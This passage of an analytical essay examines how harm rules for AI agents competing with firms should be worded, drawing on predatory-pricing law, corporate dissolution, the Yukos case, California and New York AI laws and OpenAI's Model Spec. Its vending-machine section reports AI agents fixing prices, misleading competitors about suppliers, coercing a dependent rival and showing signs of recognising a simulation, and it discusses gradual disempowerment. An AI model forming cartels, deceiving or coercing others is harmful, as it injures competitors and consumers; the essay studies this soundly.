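European Union law on predatory pricing applies only to a firm that is already dominant, meaning that it can largely ignore competitive pressure, as a bakery in a small town might. The EU's Court of Justice does not require proof that such a firm could recover its losses. Under its 1991 *AKZO* judgment, the court presumes that a dominant firm is acting unlawfully if its prices are below average variable cost, the cost per unit of things that rise with output, such as flour. Prices above this level but below average total cost are unlawful if they are part of a plan to eliminate a competitor.

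If 80p of the cost of each loaf is variable and the other 20p is for rent and ovens, a price of 70p is presumed unlawful. A price of 90p is lawful unless the rival was trying to get rid of Harbour. Motive matters again, but only for powerful firms charging within a certain range of prices.

The Court also accepts that firms will fail. In *Post Danmark* (2012), the Danish postal company had won three large leaflet-delivery customers from its main competitor, Forbruger-Kontakt. Its price for one of them, the Coop supermarket group, was below its average total cost but high enough to cover the extra cost of running a leaflet service. The Court held that this did not by itself make the price unlawful. The Danish courts had to decide whether the price was likely to drive out a competitor in a way that harmed competition and so consumers.

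The Court explained that competition law is not meant to keep less efficient competitors in business, and that fair competition may well force out firms that offer customers worse prices, choice or quality. It also pointed out that Forbruger-Kontakt had kept its delivery network going and later won back two of the three customers, including Coop.

On this approach, Harbour has little protection against a better baker. If Harbour's loaves cost £1.00 each to make, a rival that can make them for 80p may charge 90p until Harbour closes, even if the rival is dominant. The Court accepted a small exception in a second *Post Danmark* case in 2015. In a market that one firm almost completely controls, a less efficient competitor can still be useful because it puts some pressure on that firm, though the reason for the exception is again that customers benefit.

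The tests give different answers to the various ways in which Harbour might fail:

| What happens | *Tuttle v. Buck* | *OBG v Allan* | *Brooke Group* | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival undersells Harbour and makes a profit | No wrong | No wrong | No wrong | No wrong |
| An enemy opens a bakery at a loss, ruins Harbour and leaves | Wrong | No wrong, if the enemy acts alone | No wrong | No wrong, unless the enemy was already dominant |
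| The rival charges 70p and later £1.40 | Probably no wrong | No wrong | Wrong, if it was likely to recover its losses | Wrong, if it is dominant |
| The rival threatens Harbour's customers | Wrong on other grounds | Wrong | Not covered | Not covered, unless it is dominant |

In the second and third rows, Harbour suffers the same loss for much the same reason, a competitor that sells below cost. Under *Tuttle*, the wrongdoer is the competitor that wants nothing for itself, while under *Brooke Group* it is the one that expects to profit. An agent told only to avoid malice could therefore carry out the plan in the third row without breaking that instruction. An agent told only to avoid unlawful threats and lies could carry out the plan in either row.

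### Dissolution as a punishment

The state can also end a company on purpose. Delaware, where many American companies are registered, lets its attorney general ask a judge to cancel a company that has abused its legal status. As H2O describes, a Delaware court did this in November 2018 to the companies behind Backpage, a website that repeatedly advertised prostitution and child exploitation. The judge reasoned that the companies had abandoned the responsibilities of being a Delaware company and so should lose the privileges.

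Federal agents had already seized the website in April of that year, so the ruling ended legal persons that had little business left to do. It was still the worst thing anyone did to Backpage if a firm's good is its survival. If only people count, the seizure mattered much more, both to Backpage's owners and to the people exploited through its advertisements.

In older cases, whether a company lost its charter depended on how serious its misconduct was. A Tennessee trial court revoked the charter of a Nashville baseball club that kept playing on Sundays, but the state's supreme court reversed the decision in 1912 because the offence was too minor. An Illinois medical college lost its charter in 1899 for selling degrees to anyone with $25, although the court had not found it guilty of a crime. In both cases the company is the wrongdoer and the public is the victim. The judges treat a company's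 existence as something the state grants on conditions, which nobody would say of a human being's.

Ramirez (2005), in *The Science Fiction of Corporate Criminal Liability*, proposed using this power much more systematically. Under a Corporate Death Penalty Act, based partly on a bill that failed in California in 2003, a company could lose its charter after three "strikes" for serious violations. Civil settlements could count as the first two strikes, but the third would have to be a serious crime. The company would have to announce each strike in newspapers and in its financial statements.

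After a third strike, a trustee would take over. The trustee could sell the whole business to a new owner, so that the factories and jobs survived the company's dissolution. If dissolution would harm the public, the trustee could instead remove the directors and senior managers and let the innocent shareholders elect a new board. Ramirez says either outcome achieves the aim of separating criminal managers from the company's assets.

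So the "death penalty" need not destroy anything that people depend on. The proposal lets the state dissolve a company, provided that someone preserves those things. This would be a strange way to treat a being with an interest in its own survival, but it makes good sense if only people matter.

It is less certain to protect the shareholders. Ramirez argues that most would have time to sell after the first or second strike, and that those who stayed would be accepting the risk. But the share price will fall as soon as a strike is announced, so those who own shares that day will bear much of the loss whether or not they sell. Ramirez also points out that shareholders may already have gained from the crimes through higher profits. This makes the loss fair for people who have held their shares for years, but not for recent buyers.

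Trustees and lawyers are expensive too. Ramirez cites reports that professional fees in the bankruptcy of Enron, an energy company that collapsed after an accounting fraud, might exceed $700 million. The law might also apply to many companies. Ramirez cites one count that found 115 of America's 500 largest companies were convicted of a major crime or paid civil penalties for serious illegal behaviour between 1970 and 1980. Ramirez admits that dissolving or reorganising so many could cause an economic crisis.

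One of Ramirez's own examples suggests another danger, that a firm could be dissolved over a conviction that is later overturned. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had recently paid $7 million to settle charges over its audits of another client, and Ramirez thinks an early strike or two would have warned the market. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002, and it lost nearly all of its clients and staff. The US Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005. Even when a court can restore a company to the register, it cannot easily bring back tens of thousands of employees who have found other jobs.

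### Yukos

Sometimes the state is the wrongdoer. From 2004 the Russian authorities pursued Yukos, one of the country's largest oil companies, for billions of dollars in back taxes and penalties, and auctioned off its main production business. Yukos went bankrupt in 2006 and ceased to exist in November 2007.

Yukos had complained to the European Court of Human Rights in 2004. When the company was dissolved, Russia argued that the case should end. The Court allowed the complaint to continue without the legal person that had made it, because a government could otherwise defeat any company's complaint by dissolving the company.

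In 2011 the Court held that Russia had violated Yukos's rights, partly by imposing some penalties retroactively and partly by enforcing the debts disproportionately. It did not find that Russia had used the taxes as a pretext to destroy the company. Three companies that had owned most of Yukos brought a separate claim before an arbitration tribunal in The Hague, which concluded in 2014 that the taxes were a pretext and that Russia's main aim had been to bankrupt Yukos and take its assets.

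The compensation also differed. The European Court of Human Rights ordered Russia to pay about €1.9 billion for the financial loss. Because Yukos no longer existed, the money was to go to those who had held its shares when it was liquidated, or to their heirs and successors. The Court considered its finding of a violation enough redress for any non-financial harm to Yukos itself. The arbitrators awarded the three companies about $50 billion, after deducting a quarter because Yukos's own tax arrangements had contributed to its troubles.

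Belgium won nothing for the shareholders of Barcelona Traction because the rights at stake belonged to the company. Yukos's majority owners avoided this obstacle by relying on a treaty that protects investors directly. In the European case, the right did belong to the company, and the Court awarded the money to its owners. This fits the derivative view fairly well, although in a liquidation any remaining creditors would have been paid before the owners.

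Russia has not paid either sum voluntarily, although the Dutch Supreme Court rejected its last challenge to the arbitration awards in October 2025. Neither decision awarded anything to Yukos's employees for losing their jobs. Some may still benefit if the money is collected, because one of the three companies held its Yukos shares to fund their pensions.

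## Wording a harm rule for AI agents that compete with firms

Anyone drafting a harm rule for an AI agent has to decide which losses count when the agent does damage. American legislators have already faced the same choices in writing laws that regulate AI developers, though those laws don't cover how a model should treat a competitor.

### What California counts as damage

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish safety information and report serious incidents. It also defines the "catastrophic risks" that these developers assess, and that definition determines when the law treats a financial loss as seriously as people's deaths.

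*SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill for a July hearing, gives an early answer. Under the bill, a risk was catastrophic if a model might contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 100 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to "rights in money or property". The damage also had to involve a dangerous capability, such as the ability to conduct a cyberattack.

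The phrase "rights in money or property" is broad enough to cover shares and a bank's claim to repayment. If a model had hacked a large company and the company's share price had collapsed, the shareholders' losses might have counted. Losses from competition with cheaper bread would not have counted, however large, because baking is not a dangerous capability.

The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers financial loss more narrowly. It refers to damage to, or loss of, property from a single incident in which a model gives expert help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon, or escapes the control of its developer or user. It also includes incidents in which a model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed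 by a human".

That last phrase solves a problem for anyone who wants an agent to obey the criminal law. Theft usually requires a dishonest state of mind, and lawyers could dispute whether a model has one. Under California's law, all that matters is what the act would be if a person had done it.

The law also states that a loss in the value of equity (ownership stakes such as shares) does not count as damage to property. This exclusion appears in both the main provisions and those that protect whistleblowers. It is needed because the law defines property to include intangible property, which would normally cover shares. In September the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the exclusion among several changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns.

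Suppose a model hacks a listed company and destroys $600 million of its equipment and data, and the company's market value falls by $3 billion. Only the $600 million counts, so the damage is below the threshold. Excluding the fall in market value avoids counting the lost equipment twice, but it also leaves out losses that appear nowhere else, such as the profits that investors no longer expect.

The exclusion does not mention lenders. If a cyberattack ruined a company 10,000 times the size of Harbour, with losses in dollars, its shareholders would lose $2 billion and its creditors $1.5 billion. The shareholders' loss would not count. The creditors could argue that their unpaid loans are lost property and that their loss exceeds the threshold on its own, though a court might disagree.

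The July draft covered damage from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but the final law covers only a single incident. If a model attacked 100 companies over a year and cost each $20 million, the total damage would be $2 billion. The attacks could have counted as one course of conduct under the draft, but a developer could argue under the final law that no incident came near $1 billion. Because an agent may make thousands of small decisions a day, a rule for agents would do better to follow the draft.

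### New York's version

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final version on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its definition of catastrophic risk is almost identical to California's, and the New York State Senate's *Loss of equity* (2026) contains the same exclusion for shares.

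New York and California differ more on enforcement. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California gives them 15 days. New York can also fine developers up to $3 million for a repeated violation. That maximum was $30 million before the final amendments, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also defines "person", and its definition includes companies, partnerships and committees. But the bill counts deaths and serious injuries of "people". A company that trains a model can therefore be a "person" under the bill, while a company's bankruptcy would not count as a death. The bill uses a third term, "natural person", where it requires developers to give the public a way to contact them.

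Both laws protect human beings from death and injury, and protect property whoever owns it, including a company with no human owners. They do not protect a firm's survival, independence or market value. Their drafters thus avoided the question of whether outcompeting, bankrupting or dissolving a firm counts as harming a person.

| | California draft, July 2025 | California law | New York law |
|---|---|---|---|
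| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 people | More than 50 people | More than 50 people |
| Financial damage over $1 billion | To rights in money or property | To property | To property |
| Cause | An incident, scheme or course of conduct involving a dangerous capability | A single incident involving listed conduct | A single incident involving listed conduct |
| Fall in share value | Not excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

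### Harm to "users or others"

Developers also write rules for the models themselves. OpenAI publishes its rules as the *Model Spec*. One aim of the October 2025 edition was to prevent "serious harm to users or others", and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* repeats this aim.

"Others" could include Harbour Bakery Ltd, but most of the harms that this edition ruled out absolutely, such as violence, child abuse, persecution and mass surveillance, happen to human beings. Taking a competitor's customers does none of the things that its highest level of instructions, called root level, mainly prohibited: contributing to catastrophic risks, physically harming people, breaking laws and undermining the order of priority among instructions.

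OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement for situations their instructions do not cover. The new edition is organised around five values, including minimising harm. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm means respecting strict safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions.

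Harbour's closure is a foreseeable consequence of selling bread for 20% less on the same street, but a model can take that consequence into account and still go ahead. Care, another of the five values, includes attending to the circumstances of people affected and following social and professional norms. The norms of trade allow price cuts. So the most natural reading is that serious harm means crossing one of the firm boundaries, while a competitor's lost sales are at most something to consider.

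The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). He reports that the absolute prohibitions are unchanged, and that the description of root-level rules now puts more emphasis on obeying the law and less on preventing physical harm. This makes competition law more prominent for a model that runs a shop. The new edition adds that models should not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden act or doing it indirectly, so an agent that may not sabotage a competitor may not hire another agent to do it.

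Another change, which could matter more to Harbour, moved the instruction to control side effects from root level to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. A shop's owner might be able to tell the agent not to worry about side effects on other businesses, as long as it broke no higher rule. Mowshowitz regrets the change. A bakery that will lawfully put 12 people out of work is a difficult case, and he also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

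### Competing vending machines

A harm rule has to work on agents under pressure to make money. The company Andon Labs tests AI agents with Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a year. In the Arena version, several models run competing machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but each is scored on its own bank balance.

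In February 2026 Andon Labs described how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 behaved when told to do whatever it took to maximise that balance. In the Arena it persuaded its three competitors to fix prices, at $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers, kept its own cheap suppliers secret, and sold stock at a large markup to a competitor that had run short.

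These tactics need different treatment. Price-fixing is illegal in most countries, and misleading a competitor about suppliers is dishonest, but charging a high price to someone who has run out of chocolate bars is ordinary, if unfriendly, business. A rule that protected firms from harm would be hard to apply to price-fixing, since only the buyers lose.

Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes a more aggressive plan by an early version. The model made a competitor dependent on it for supplies, then threatened to cut them off to control the competitor's prices. In this case the competitor lost its independence, much as a company does in a takeover.

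Opus 4.6 finished the single-player version with about $8,000 on average. That version had no competitors, so the result measures how well the model buys and sells but is no evidence of how it treats competitors.

The Arena has no police, no competition authority and no real people whose livelihoods are at stake, and its instruction almost invites ruthlessness. Andon Labs also saw signs that Opus 4.6 knew it was in a simulation. A model that treats the exercise as a game may fix prices there but refuse to do so in a real shop. OpenAI's new Model Spec tries to prevent this difference by telling models to treat side effects as real, even in an apparent simulation, unless explicitly instructed otherwise. We can't estimate from the Arena how often real agents would form cartels, but it does show that a capable model can come up with one without anybody suggesting it, which is reason enough to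 mention cartels in the rule.

### Five possible rules

A developer who wants an agent to compete without behaving like this could give it any of the following rules:

1. **All legal persons.** Never harm a human being or a company.
2. **Humans only.** Never harm a human being.
3. **Legal wrongs.** Never do anything that would be unlawful if a human did it.
4. **Listed means.** Never use violence, threats of unlawful acts, deception, theft, unauthorised access to computers, or agreements with competitors about prices or customers.
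5. **Weighing.** If an action would cost any human being more than £5,000, take it only if people's total gains are greater than the losses of that size.

Rules 1, 2 and 5 need a baseline, which here is what would have happened if the agent had not acted. A loss that would have occurred anyway therefore does not count. The table applies each rule to five cases.

| Case | All legal persons | Humans only | Legal wrongs | Listed means | Weighing |
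|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival sells cheaper bread | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if buyers gain enough |
| A rival sells below cost to close Harbour, then overcharges | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden where competition law forbids it | Allowed | Depends on the forecast, and ignores small overcharges |
| A bidder makes a hostile offer and plans job cuts | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if the gains look large enough |
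| An unpaid flour merchant asks a court to wind up a bakery | Forbidden | Forbidden if owners or staff lose by it | Allowed if the debt is due and undisputed | Allowed | Usually allowed |
| A rival sabotages a firm's servers | Forbidden | Forbidden if a human loses by it | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed if nobody loses more than £5,000 |

### Rules that forbid harm

The first two rules stop the rival bakery from opening and the flour merchant from using a legal remedy for unpaid creditors. If the agent does nothing, the merchant goes unpaid, but a rule that only forbids the agent to cause harm doesn't count that loss.

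The baseline helps a little in the merchant's case. If the bakery is so deep in debt that its shares are already worthless and it would have closed within a month, the petition costs its owners nothing and its staff a few weeks' pay, but that lost pay is enough for Rule 2 to forbid the petition.

Rule 1 protects more than Rule 2 only when a company loses something and no human does, as with theft from an ownerless company or the closure of an empty one. Rules 3 and 4 forbid the theft but not the closure.

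### Following the law

Rule 3 gives the answers most people would expect in all five cases, largely because judges and legislators have spent centuries on cases like these. But it leaves the agent with two difficulties.

Laws differ from place to place. A banker who opens a barber shop purely to ruin the local barber may be liable in Minnesota but not in England. An agent that sells online in 30 countries could follow the strictest law on every point. That would be safe, but it might forbid things that are normal in the other 29. It seems more sensible to apply the law of the place where the competitor or customer is, as companies generally have to do already.

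The other is that some legal wrongs are routine. A shop that pays a supplier three days late has usually broken a contract, and so has one that cancels an order and pays compensation. Read strictly, Rule 3 would stop an agent from doing either, even when the supplier would rather have the compensation than fill the order. The rule could make an exception for breaches that the agent promptly puts right. The exception would have to exclude fraud and theft, because otherwise a rich agent could treat fines for them as a cost of doing business.

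Rule 3 is hard to apply to predatory pricing because the agent may not know its market share or its chance of recovering its losses. But it does know its own costs, so it could notice that it had been selling below cost for months while planning to raise prices after a competitor closed, and ask its owner to get legal advice.

### Listing forbidden means

An agent following Rule 4 only has to know what it is doing. It does not need to predict who will lose money or decide whether a company has interests. California's law works in roughly the same way, but adds a threshold of $1 billion. An agent's rule should have no such threshold, since sabotage is wrong even if it costs a bakery only £500.

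A list of banned methods fails when someone thinks of a method that is not on it. Rule 4 allows the agent to buy all the flour in the county and leave other bakers with none. It also allows the plan in which a competitor becomes dependent on the agent for supplies, because it is usually lawful to refuse to supply someone or to threaten to do so. If the list banned all threats, the agent could not tell a flour merchant that it will buy elsewhere unless the price comes down.

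Each method the developer adds to the rule may make it too broad. If the developer bans selling below cost, the agent can no longer sell yesterday's loaves for 30p at closing time and will have to throw them away. Banning only below-cost sales "intended to close a competitor" would let the agent sell the loaves, but the agent would then have to judge its own motives, and a model trained to make money may describe them too favourably.

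Rules 3 and 4 work better together. The law covers methods that nobody thought to list, including many abuses by dominant firms. The list gives the agent something definite to check and rules out methods that no agent should use, even where the law is unclear or unenforced. Any such rule should also include OpenAI's addition about delegation, since an agent could otherwise comply with the rule by hiring other agents to do the sabotage.

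### Weighing large losses

Of the five rules, only Rule 5 lets the agent compete while requiring it to take into account that 12 people are about to lose their jobs, but the rule's arithmetic has problems.

In the ordinary case, Harbour's 12 employees and the family that owns it lose £461,000 between them, all in amounts over £5,000. The bank's loss doesn't count because it is spread among thousands of the bank's own shareholders. Assuming no supplier loses more than £5,000 either, the customers' savings of £120,000 a year exceed the counted losses after a little under four years, compared with just over five when every loss counts.

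The agent may then open the shop if it expects to keep its prices low for four years. Because it wants to open the shop, it has an incentive to predict that it will keep them low.

The £5,000 threshold causes a worse problem with predatory pricing. A monopolist that overcharges 1,000 customers by a total of £150,000 a year takes only £150 from each. The agent ignores all of these losses because each is below the threshold, although preventing them is the main reason for having a law against predatory pricing. A customer would need to overpay for more than 33 years to lose £5,000.

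The hostile bid shows the same fault in reverse. Suppose the bidder pays £5 million more than the market price for a company's shares. The company's shareholders gain £5 million and the bidder's shareholders lose the same amount, so there is no net gain. But if the bidder has 10,000 shareholders, each loses £500, which is below the threshold. The agent would therefore count the £5 million gain and ignore the equal loss. On those figures, it could approve the bid even if more than 200 people were dismissed and lost £21,750 each.

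Applying the threshold to gains as well would remove this bias, but then the £120 each customer saves on bread would not count either, and the agent could never open the bakery. Removing the threshold altogether would make the agent add up every small gain and loss in the town before changing a price, which is the kind of calculation competition is supposed to make unnecessary.

A threshold is more useful for deciding when the agent should stop and tell someone. An agent that expects its plan to cost a dozen people most of a year's pay could tell its owner before going ahead. The owner might open the shop anyway but offer jobs to Harbour's bakers, or choose a street with no bakery. The agent would not have to calculate whether the town was better off, and a human would make the decision. The owner may not be impartial about Harbour's interests, but the same is true of human bakers.

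### When an AI outcompetes almost every firm

Each of the five cases involves one firm. Suppose instead that AI agents win the customers of nearly every firm in nearly every trade by offering better goods at lower prices, without lying, threatening anyone or breaking a law. Rules 3 and 4 allow every step, and competition law would probably allow most of them.

The usual defence of competition is that the public gains more than the losers lose. In Harbour's case, this depends heavily on the rest of the economy. The estimate that each baker loses £21,750 is based on workers in an economy where many displaced people eventually found other jobs. If AI has taken those jobs too, a baker on £25,000 a year with 20 years left to work loses £500,000. Twelve bakers together lose £6 million, in addition to the £350,000 that Harbour's investors lose.

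£6,350,000 ÷ £120,000 a year ≈ 53 years

The customers' savings would now take 53 years, instead of five, to match the losses. The rival still sells the same bread at the same price, and only the bakers' alternatives have changed.

Customers lose too, because most of them also work for a living. If a household's wages fall from £25,000 to £5,000, prices must fall by 80% for it to buy as much as before. If its wages fall to nothing and it has no savings, shares or benefits, it can't buy anything at a price above zero. Heath's test relies on gains to outsiders, and few people are outsiders once nearly every trade is affected.

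*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, raises a broader concern. Economies and governments serve people partly because firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill these roles, firms and states have less reason to look after people. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies may become able to ignore its citizens, as a government funded by oil can.

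Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen gradually, without any AI system seizing power. Firms replace their staff because their competitors do, and a firm or country that refuses falls behind. The effects also reinforce each other. Wealthy AI companies can influence laws and public opinion, which can then make it harder for people to regain control of the economy.

One reply is that people would still own the AI companies. If the agents do what their owners want, the profits go to human beings to spend as they like. This is a good answer to the claim that humanity as a whole must lose out, though it would hold even if the only owners were a few thousand very rich shareholders. It helps Harbour's bakers less, because they own no shares in the rival.

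Even if AI can do everything better, people may still have work, but it might not pay enough to live on. An economist might also point out that people have predicted the end of work before, and that new kinds of jobs appeared. People may keep working at whatever they do least badly, and some customers will pay extra for a human nurse or baker. But the cost of having an AI do the same job limits the wage someone can earn, and that cost may keep falling.

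The most important reply is that voters could tax the AI companies and share out the money, or give every citizen shares in them, before most people lost their economic influence. The defence of competition would then still hold, because cheap goods greatly benefit people who can pay for them. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that governments may become less willing to do this just as it becomes more necessary. Studying ordinary businesses such as bakeries can't settle that disagreement, but it suggests that timing matters, because a country that makes these arrangements while it still depends on its workers has less need to rely on anyone's goodwill.

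So at this scale the usual defence holds only if people who lose in one market can still live decently from something else, which was a safe assumption in Harbour's case. Philosophers who think competitors do wrong only when they violate rights would say that the AI still wrongs nobody, however many firms close. But on Cornell's view, the freedom to compete lasts only while competition serves its purpose, and it is hard to argue that impoverishing most of the public does.

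A single agent can't use either view to decide what to do. Suppose 1,000 agents each plan to open one bakery. Each can correctly say that its own shop would make almost no difference to the national job market. Rule 5 would let most of them go ahead, because workers lose a limited amount when a competing firm closes while other jobs are still available. By the time the losses are large enough for the rule to stop the next bakery, those other jobs are gone. Forbidding the last agent to open its shop would save 12 jobs but wouldn't help the workers who lost theirs earlier.

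Preventing this is a job for governments, which can see the whole economy and can tax, regulate and pay benefits. The rule for agents can help by protecting people's ability to use those powers. It could allow an agent to sell bread more cheaply than anyone else in the country but forbid it to turn commercial success into political control. For example, the agent could not deceive voters about a proposed tax on AI companies or threaten to cut off a town's food unless the council drops a regulation. OpenAI's Model Spec already includes a commitment not to let its models be used to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic processes.
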